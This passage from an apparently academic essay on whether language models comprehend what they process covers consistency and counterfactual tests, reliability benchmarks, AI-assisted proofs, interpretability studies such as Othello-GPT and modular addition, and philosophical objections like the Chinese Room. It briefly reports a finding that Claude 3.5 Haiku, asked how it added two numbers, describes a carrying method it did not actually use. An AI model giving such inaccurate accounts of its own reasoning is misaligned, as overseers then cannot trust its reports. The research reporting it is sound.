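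Dragonevskiy tested four small open models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights. When the questions all had the same format, the typical guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. In a later analysis, Dragonevskiy found larger contradictions between formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average profit across formats was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. These results deserve less weight because Dragonevskiy looked for them only after the planned measure had shown almost nothing.

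The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its inconsistent answers about the heights of mountains could be exploited for a typical profit of 0.43. Dragonevskiy concludes that it understands "capital of" but not "higher than". The claim that it understands "capital of" goes too far, because a model can be consistent without knowing anything. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 can't be exploited, and neither can someone who consistently believes the earth is flat. When Dragonevskiy trained a model to avoid contradictions, some runs ended with it giving 0.5 to everything. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts prevented this in most runs. Consistency tests can reveal a failure of comprehension, but passing them is weak evidence of comprehension unless the answers are also informative and true.

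### "What if" questions

Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's idea that understanding how something works means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" EQUATION can answer many of these. For example, it can calculate that on an invented planet where g is 7, an object would fall 0.5 × 7 × 4 = 14 metres in 2 seconds. LOOK-UP, whose measurements all come from Earth, can only give the Earth figure of 19.6 metres.

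These questions rule out the possibility that a system has learned facts without learning what those facts depend on. They can also show more precisely what a system understands. For example, if we ask how the fall would change in thicker air, EQUATION gives the same answer as before, because its formula has no term for air.

For a language model, the change should be one that nobody is likely to have written about. An invented planet makes a better test than the Moon, because the internet has plenty of text about falling on the Moon. The example of the traveller to York can also be changed to make a test. If the meeting were an hour earlier and the train had to arrive before nine, the £9 train would be too late and the £14 train would be the right choice.

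### Answering easy questions every time

All of these tests can be scored by a model's average accuracy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that models can't train on them.

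The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but their average fell to 86% when they had to solve all four variants across repeated tries.

Occasional slips alone could produce a fall of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The perfect score with several tries suggests that the models had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them successfully.

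The exam is also harder than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. Misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The results are therefore a better guide to how reliably models interpret images than to how well they comprehend text. They still matter to anyone who relies on a model for long tasks, because a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail a 23-step task about half the time.

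### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

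Retrieval can't explain the proof as a whole. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, so no training text contained one. A model could have retrieved many of the pieces, such as known lemmas and standard techniques, but human mathematicians use those too. Producing the proof still required choosing the right pieces, supplying the missing ones and fitting them together.

Blind trial and error could not have found the proof either. A proof checker can reject invalid steps, but an enormous number of valid steps lead nowhere, and the checker doesn't identify the useful ones. Choosing useful steps throughout such a long proof requires using information about the mathematical objects involved, which is what functional comprehension means in mathematics.

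It is less clear how much of that comprehension was Claude's. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a mathematician, a model and a proof checker can do together, a combination Chen and colleagues would call a distributed system. If Alpöge supplied the decisive idea and Claude worked out the details, Claude still did a great deal of new mathematics, but the proof would be weaker evidence that it can find such ideas itself. A full record of their exchanges would help settle this, as would giving the same model another open problem without a mathematician's guidance.

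OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, involved a more automated search. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even when agents do the searching, people can disagree about where the main idea came from.

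The same kind of model can prove a famous theorem and miscount coffee mugs partly because failed attempts count against it only in the second task. If an attempt has a 1% chance of success and a checker can recognise success, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success more than 99% of the time. The 495 or so failures do no harm. *Humanity's First Exam* requires success on every attempt, so a single failure loses the point. Mathematics with a proof checker therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but not how reliably. The proof also doesn't show that Claude comprehends leases, because in a system with strange intelligence, ability in one domain is an uncertain guide to ability in another.

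### When performance misleads

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, its underlying ability. Performance can exceed competence, as it did for the network that relied on rulers. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers. The exam is good evidence about people partly because, as The Yale Review points out, tests for humans are designed on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

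Performance can also fall short of competence. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one of the letters labelling the answer options matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". The software read each answer from its first token, so it recorded some answers as their opposites. Dragonevskiy discovered the problem and discarded the run. Anyone who trusted the scores would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know certain facts.

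When a model succeeds, we should remove possible shortcuts and see whether it still succeeds. We should also retest a model that fails after removing possible obstacles. For example, if it answers correctly once we relabel the options, the labels caused the failure. Millière and Buckner recommend such controlled experiments, along with studying the processing inside the model.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because a defender can dismiss any failure as mere performance, and a critic can do the same with any success. Such an explanation is credible only if it identifies a particular obstacle or shortcut and predicts what will happen without it. For example, if models miscount mugs only because they answer too quickly, extra reasoning should fix the errors. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that much of the trouble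 lies in how the models perceive images.

### Whether people make the same errors

Defenders of language models often reply that people are inconsistent too. Even experts are inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded computing students' work with the same marking guide. They agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict, and they were inconsistent even when regrading the same work.

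On some measures, models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of the same questions about values. People gave the same answer about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and eight other models 100%. But Scout agreed with two opposing statements about personality about 21% of the time, more often than people did. *CogGym* (2026) found that a model's repeated answers to the same question varied much less than the answers of different people. That comparison doesn't measure how consistent each person is, since people can disagree with one another without contradicting themselves.

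Although a model's errors still count as failures, these results refute the argument that a system comprehends nothing if it ever contradicts itself, because by that standard people comprehend nothing either.

The reply also doesn't address the main claim by Mancoridis and colleagues, that models fail in ways people don't. Many people can explain what a sonnet is without being able to write a good one. It is harder to imagine an adult who correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills the gap in a simple poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then notices that it doesn't. But we don't know how rare this is. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who can define the 32 concepts, then compare them with the models on how often they fail and whether they can spot their own mistakes.

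## Testing comprehension by what happens inside a model

A model's internal structure stays the same from one case to the next, so it can help us predict what the model will do in untested cases. That makes the structure relevant under a functional definition, which gives us no reason to care about it for its own sake. We would trust EQUATION with a fall of 10 seconds, even if we had never tried one, because we know it contains the formula.

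*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but another model could get the same score by relying much more on shortcuts. To check the model's record on similar cases instead, the doctor would need to know which cases are similar, and that depends on the disease the doctor is trying to diagnose.

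They also describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but when the researchers looked inside, they found that it was using actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Swapping one actor's name for another often reversed the classification. A purely behavioural test could have exposed this too, but only if somebody had thought to change the names.

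### Information, use and error

Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: information, use and misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner explain how to test them by examining whether a model represents whether a subject is singular or plural. The model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinets" with "is".

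Suppose that the model has only two activations at the point where we look, instead of thousands. We record them for many sentences and label each sentence singular or plural. We then fit a probe, which here is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The x's are the activations, and fitting the probe sets the w's and b. A positive score means plural. Suppose the fitted values are w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. If "The keys to the cabinet" produces the activations (3, 1), its score is 3 − 1 = 2, so the probe classifies it as plural. If "The key to the cabinets" produces (1, 2), its score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as singular. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry *information* about number.

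But the model might not use that information. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, a probe only puts an upper limit on the relevant information that the model could be using. To test whether the model uses it, we remove the information and check whether the model makes more mistakes. Changing (3, 1) to (2, 2) and (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) gives both sentences a score of 0, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. The sum of each pair of activations, which might carry other information, stays the same. If the model now gets more verbs wrong, it was using what we removed. Lasri and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less often.

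To test for *misrepresentation*, suppose another sentence has a singular subject, but the model mistakenly continues it with "are", and the probe classifies the model's activations, (2, 1), as plural. We shift them to (1, 2), which the probe classifies as singular, and change nothing else. If the model now writes "is", we have evidence that it made the mistake because it represented a singular subject as plural. Millière and Buckner describe this step as a possible test but don't report a result.

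They think the possibility of error matters because otherwise anything that causes a state would count as what the state represents. If a frog's brain cell responds to flies and sometimes to bees, we could say it correctly represents "fly or bee" and never makes a mistake. To say it misrepresents a bee as a fly, we need a reason to think its function is to detect flies. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. A model could represent "key" as singular and still write "are" for some other reason. The corrected-error test is still useful in practice because it helps locate the cause of a mistake.

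### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times after a player places it, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

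Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists such as "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4". They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves reliably. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how the experiment ruled out that the model had simply memorised games. Li and colleagues withheld from training every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in them.

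They then fitted probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Probes that used only a weighted sum made many errors. More flexible probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error rate to 1.7%.

However, Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that the activations record only the list of moves, and that a flexible probe has learned the rules of Othello and works out the board from that list. Later work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) makes this much less likely. They tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Simple weighted sums of the activations could then recover the board almost perfectly. A weighted sum is too simple to work out all the changes of colour, so the model must have computed most of them. Representing the board this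 way also makes sense because the rule for a legal move is then the same whichever colour is playing.

The interventions provide the strongest evidence. Li and colleagues edited the model's activations so that a probe would classify a black disc as white, but left the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein add that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model therefore can't have memorised moves for those boards.

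### Local rules or a coherent map

Millière and Buckner use "world model" in a minimal sense, to mean an internal structure that mirrors relations in some domain and that the system depends on to succeed. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. But people often expect more from a world model, such as one consistent set of rules for the whole domain, or the ability to simulate future moves. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT can simulate future moves.

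The model doesn't seem to have one consistent set of rules either. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that it relies on many local rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. Nanda and colleagues also found that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. With few squares left, cruder rules may work well enough.

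These findings are consistent with the intervention results, since a model can use some local rules to keep track of the board and others to choose a move. But they suggest that the model's rules may not cover positions that were rare in its training games, whereas a player who knows the general rule can apply it to any position.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) developed tests for such gaps based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The theorem concerns systems with a finite number of states, such as a taxi that is always at one of a city's junctions. It states that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If two routes end at the same junction, a model with a coherent map should allow the same further turns after both. If they end at different junctions, the model should allow some sequence of turns after one route that it rejects after the other, even if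 the same next turns are legal after both. A test that checks only whether the next turn is legal can miss both kinds of failure.

Vafa and colleagues applied this approach to Othello, to logic puzzles and to a model trained on the turns that taxis took through Manhattan. Nearly all the taxi model's turns were legal, but the map its answers implied contained impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east, and jumps over intervening streets. The model's performance also fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

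Queloz and Beckmann dispute this conclusion, citing their own work with Freitas (2026). They report recovering an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's activations. On long journeys and detours, however, the model represented the taxi's position on the map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were at another junction. If they are right, Vafa and colleagues were wrong about what the model had learned, though not about how it would behave on detours. The diagnosis matters for fixing the model, because better tracking of the taxi's position might be enough.

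### From memorising to calculating

Nanda and colleagues also studied a model that seems to have learned a general rule. They trained a very small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They trained the model on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The model soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. In this study, grokking happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a list of stored answers.

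Beckmann and Queloz explain the method that the model learned. It represents each number as an angle, with 113 steps making a full circle, and adds two numbers by combining their angles. The following identity lets it do so using only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on how close c is to the total:

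score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many times faster the angle turns than in the basic version. With k = 1, the right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, but its neighbours score nearly as much. A higher k separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The model therefore adds up the scores for several speeds. Two speeds, 1 and 40, are enough to show why this helps with 55 + 71:

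| Candidate answer | Score at speed 1 | Score at speed 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Only 13 scores highly at both speeds. The actual model used five.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by disabling parts of the network at various points in training. They measured how well the model performed without the parts that did the calculation, and how well it performed with only those parts. The calculation developed gradually while the model was still doing badly on new sums, and accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked inside could therefore have seen the general method forming before test scores improved. This is a good example of internal structure predicting behaviour, although the task is far simpler than reading a lease.

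### What researchers have found in larger models

A large language model represents far more things than a small one, and researchers don't know in advance what to probe for. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature. Beckmann and Queloz note that people still debate whether the model itself uses these features, so interventions matter here too.

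Templeton and colleagues (2024) used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were all to the bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a medical question. Their prompt described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. A model could produce this answer by matching words that often occur together, or by identifying a likely disease and recalling its other symptoms. The researchers found that the description activated features for pre-eclampsia, a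 dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for other symptoms of the disease. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits its second hypothesis, a disorder of the bile ducts. This is strong evidence that the model used a likely diagnosis to answer this one question, though the method reconstructs the model's computation only approximately.

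Some mechanisms are more general. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Like the small model, it represents numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 shares a position with 4, 9 and 19, but larger circles separate them.

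Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a less tidy way. For 36 + 59, one set of features gives an approximate sum of around 92, and another gives the last digit, 5. Together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying a digit, as taught in schools, which is correct arithmetic but not the method it used.

All these models date from 2024, and nobody can trace everything that happens inside a much larger one. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the findings still show what transformers can learn, and they cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better. Newer models therefore probably contain similar mechanisms, but we would have to look inside a particular model to know whether it uses one for a particular task.

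### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz regard understanding as grasping connections and divide it into three tiers. Each tier builds on the one before and requires its own evidence.

| Tier | What the model has to do | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Connect different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them and to little else, and that affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
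| State of the world | Connect features into facts, and update them when things change | Facts that a probe can read and whose alteration changes the output to match | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Use one procedure to produce many facts | A traceable mechanism that works on new cases and accounts for the model's success | Addition that wraps around at 113 |

A model can reach different tiers on different tasks. It might have a feature for leases and represent the fact that a particular lease bans dogs, yet lack a general procedure for applying exceptions. The tiers describe what a model learned in training, which Beckmann and Queloz call "crystallised" understanding. They distinguish this from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem, which Chollet's ARC puzzles test.

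Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind mostly stopped a model from reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model is a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run at the same time, and they don't claim that it always uses the best ones. They think this mix is a reason to trust a model less than a person who explains many things with a few principles.

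In their September 2026 account, which they call polyphonic, they view the mixture more favourably. On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the subject and would reliably give correct results. The model must contain such mechanisms, activate them, apply them correctly and let them determine the output. The mechanisms don't have to form one neat procedure. Neither the rough estimate nor the last digit is enough to find 36 + 59, but combining them is reliable, so using a crude rule doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

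The mechanisms can also differ from case to case. Chen and colleagues (2026, not the group that wrote *Machine understanding*) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small part of the network that could perform a task without the rest. They found several such parts, with little overlap between them. So finding that one good mechanism is inactive doesn't show that the model is guessing, because another may be producing the answer.

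The tiers classify what a model has learned, while the polyphonic account also covers whether this knowledge controls the answer. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, or how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, or how reliably they determine what the model does. They suggest that GPT-4o may have had some understanding of the ABAB rhyme scheme even though it explained the scheme correctly and then broke it. The tenant with a dog needs a model with both depth and hold, since one that could apply the exception in clause 19 but usually doesn't is not much use.

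Like the distinction between performance and competence, this account could be used to excuse almost any failure unless someone finds the mechanism. Rai and colleagues (2025) found such mechanisms in models balancing brackets. The models contained reliable mechanisms, but unreliable ones outweighed them. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Nobody has shown anything comparable for GPT-4o's rhymes, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had a suitable mechanism.

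### Five conditions on representation

Comprehension in the tiered sense depends on representation, and philosophers disagree about what representation requires. Goldstein and Levinstein avoid choosing a theory by collecting five conditions from different theories and arguing that language models meet each of them:

- **Information.** Internal states must carry information about the world. The probes that read Othello-GPT's board show that its states carry information about the game.
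- **Causal power.** These states must affect what the system does. The edited boards are their main example.
- **Familiar patterns of reasoning.** The states must combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. In one study, GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop much as people do, giving more weight to the object's physical structure and use than to the reason someone made it.
- **Structure.** Relations between the states must mirror relations between the things they represent. After seeing a few examples of how numbers encode shades of red, GPT-3 could work out the numbers for shades of blue.
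- **Selection.** Something like evolution must have shaped the states for their role. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss.

The evidence for the third condition seems weakest. Goldstein and Levinstein mention contrary results, including the incoherent taxi map and the failure of models that learn "A is B" to infer "B is A". They suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but depend heavily on context. They also say that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of them less fully than a language model does.

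The disagreement over the fifth condition is more basic. Goldstein and Levinstein think that reducing the training loss is enough to give internal states a function. Millière and Buckner agree that it gives states the function of tracking grammar, but doubt that predicting text can give them the function of tracking the world. They cite an argument that post-training can do this, because it rewards factually accurate answers. If that argument is right, the finished assistant might represent facts about railways even if the base model represented only facts about text.

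### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Even a very accurate probe can measure the wrong thing. Researchers have fitted probes to statements with known answers to test whether models represent statements as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that did well on simple statements and found that they did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

A result worse than chance shows that the probes made systematic errors. Suppose a probe has learned to recognise familiar facts. It correctly labels "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but it also labels "Paris is *not* the capital of France" as true because the two sentences contain almost the same words. Testing the probe only on positive statements would not reveal this error.

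Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work that partly answers this objection. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that sufficiently large models have a clear internal direction for truth, and that shifting activations along it changes whether the model treats a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues found two directions. Roughly, one separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other does so for positive statements but is reversed for negated ones. The two directions always agree on positive statements, so a probe fitted only to those may rely on the wrong one. The early probes may therefore have failed because of how researchers fitted them, not because the models lacked a general representation of truth.

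Herrmann and Levinstein propose stricter standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To count as a belief, an internal state should be accurate most of the time, fit logically with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model does. The negation test checks for logical fit. For a lease, a probe that classifies "the tenant may keep a dog" as true should classify "the tenant may not keep a dog" as false.

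### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede object more broadly that probes and interventions can't establish what a state is unless we also observe how the model behaves in many contexts. Their example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is telling the truth, without believing it. The two states can have the same effect in court but different effects elsewhere, for example when the lawyer decides whether to lend the client money. A probe that reads "true" from a model's activations in one kind of prompt can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

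Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers find only the concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, simple probes failed when researchers looked for black and white pieces but succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what their feathers contribute to flight.

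This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but the better studies already combine probes with behavioural evidence. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and then checked which moves it predicted. The intervention would have shown nothing if they hadn't observed the model's behaviour. They also needed the probe to know which activations to edit and which moves to expect, because they couldn't have learned this by watching the model play.

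The objection does show that testing an intervention in one context isn't enough. Functional comprehension requires using information across the situations where it matters, even if it doesn't require belief in the full sense. In the lease example, we could look for the activations that represent whether the tenant may keep a dog and edit them from yes to no. If the model then answered "no" when asked directly but still cited the exception when drafting the letter to the landlord, we would have found a state it uses to answer questions, but would still have to find what it uses to write letters.

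## The objection that statistics over text cannot carry meaning

Even if researchers found the activations that a model uses to write to the landlord, and changed the letter by editing them, many people would still deny that the model understands the lease. They would argue that it has never met a dog or paid rent, and that it learned by fitting probabilities to strings of characters, which can't give those characters any meaning.

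Some versions of this objection imply that the model will fail at something, such as giving advice about a situation unlike any in its training text, and we can test whether it does. Other versions would still apply if the model never made a mistake. Most of the famous arguments combine the two, so it helps to ask what a model would get wrong if each argument were sound.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle uses the rules to match the characters by their shapes and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that it can't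 understand Chinese just by running a program.

Searle later reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough by itself for semantics.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the story of the room is supposed to support.

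According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, much like a computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But suppose somebody hands this Searle a lease in Chinese, and he writes, in Chinese, that the exception in clause 19 allows the tenant's dog. If we then ask him in English whether the tenant may keep the dog, he has no idea. The information in the lease guides his Chinese answers and nothing else he says or does. On a functional definition, we can say that the procedure comprehends the lease, while the English speaker carrying it out doesn't. Searle finds it absurd to credit the procedure with its own understanding. Defenders of the systems reply can answer that the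 two sets of abilities are still separate, even though they are in the same head.

The robot reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for a dog has some connection with dogs. Searle answers that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, because it adds a connection to the world. He also argues that the addition doesn't help, because the camera's signals would reach the room as more symbols, and he could send out symbols that moved the robot's arms without knowing that they did so.

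Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't predict that the room will make mistakes, and it gives no reason to expect a language model to misread a document. He argues against the idea that the right function is sufficient for understanding. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cites him for the view that a system could pass the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, without being intelligent. Adopting a functional definition therefore sidesteps the argument without refuting it. If "comprehension" means the ability to use information appropriately, the room comprehends Chinese by definition. There may still be another kind of understanding that the room lacks, and the definition can't settle whether there is.

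The third premise also gets much of its appeal from our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese. That sense comes from imagining someone leafing through a book, which is a poor guide to a process on the scale of GPT-3. The model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. Searle could fairly reply that slowness makes no difference to the logic of his argument.

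### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. It concerns how a system's symbols can have meaning independently of how people interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry leads to other entries. They could learn which strings of characters go together, but not that one of them refers to dogs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies Harnad's problem to language models.

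Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as older programs, and questioned whether such systems can understand. Harnad was concerned only with how programs that manipulate explicit symbols could connect those symbols to the things they stand for, and he hoped to solve this problem by combining the programs with neural networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neural networks trained on text have the same problem, because a list of numbers that stands for the word "dog" is no more obviously connected to dogs than the word is.

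But a language model learns from much more than definitions, and the patterns in its training text partly reflect the structure of the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid drawn with text characters. GPT-3 could then use direction words that weren't in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

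Compass directions illustrate why the model needed examples. North, east, south and west are each a quarter-turn clockwise from the one before, with north following west. If we move every label round by one place, so that "north" means east, "east" means south and so on, all these relations still hold. The relations alone therefore allow four interpretations, and one example is enough to choose between them. Text contains other clues, such as the fact that the sun rises in the east, but these too connect "east" to other words.

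Harnad's problem suggests a testable failure. Someone with only the dictionary couldn't pick out the dog from a row of animals. But if the dictionary were big enough, it is much less clear why they should fail at questions that people ask and answer in writing.

### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other person asks for help fighting off a bear, and the octopus can't give any, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

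The objection is weak if it is read as a prediction about performance, as the bear example suggests. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has read much of what people have published about bears, including safety leaflets and hunters' memoirs. A fair test would use a situation that nobody has written about, like the invented planet with its own gravity.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe a harder task for the octopus, finding out which object is a coconut. Skill with the word "coconut" won't help if the octopus knows nothing about what any other word refers to. This is a limitation of a system that takes in only text, but it matters only for some uses. A tenant who sends a photograph and asks whether the animal counts as a dog needs a system that can recognise dogs, but one who asks what clause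 19 says doesn't.

According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from text alone. On that account, the octopus wouldn't understand what it says however well it replies, even if its advice about the bear saved someone's life.

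Lecture slides by Bender add that babies need interaction to learn a language, and that hearing it on television or radio isn't enough. This is relevant to how children learn, but language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters, as Millière and Buckner point out, so we can't assume that what is too little for a baby is too little for every learner. In a 2022 survey cited by Van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

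### Stochastic parrots

In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell) called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), because the models put together pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the paper's central passage sentence by sentence. In that passage, Bender and colleagues deny that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate or on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

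These three denials need different evidence:

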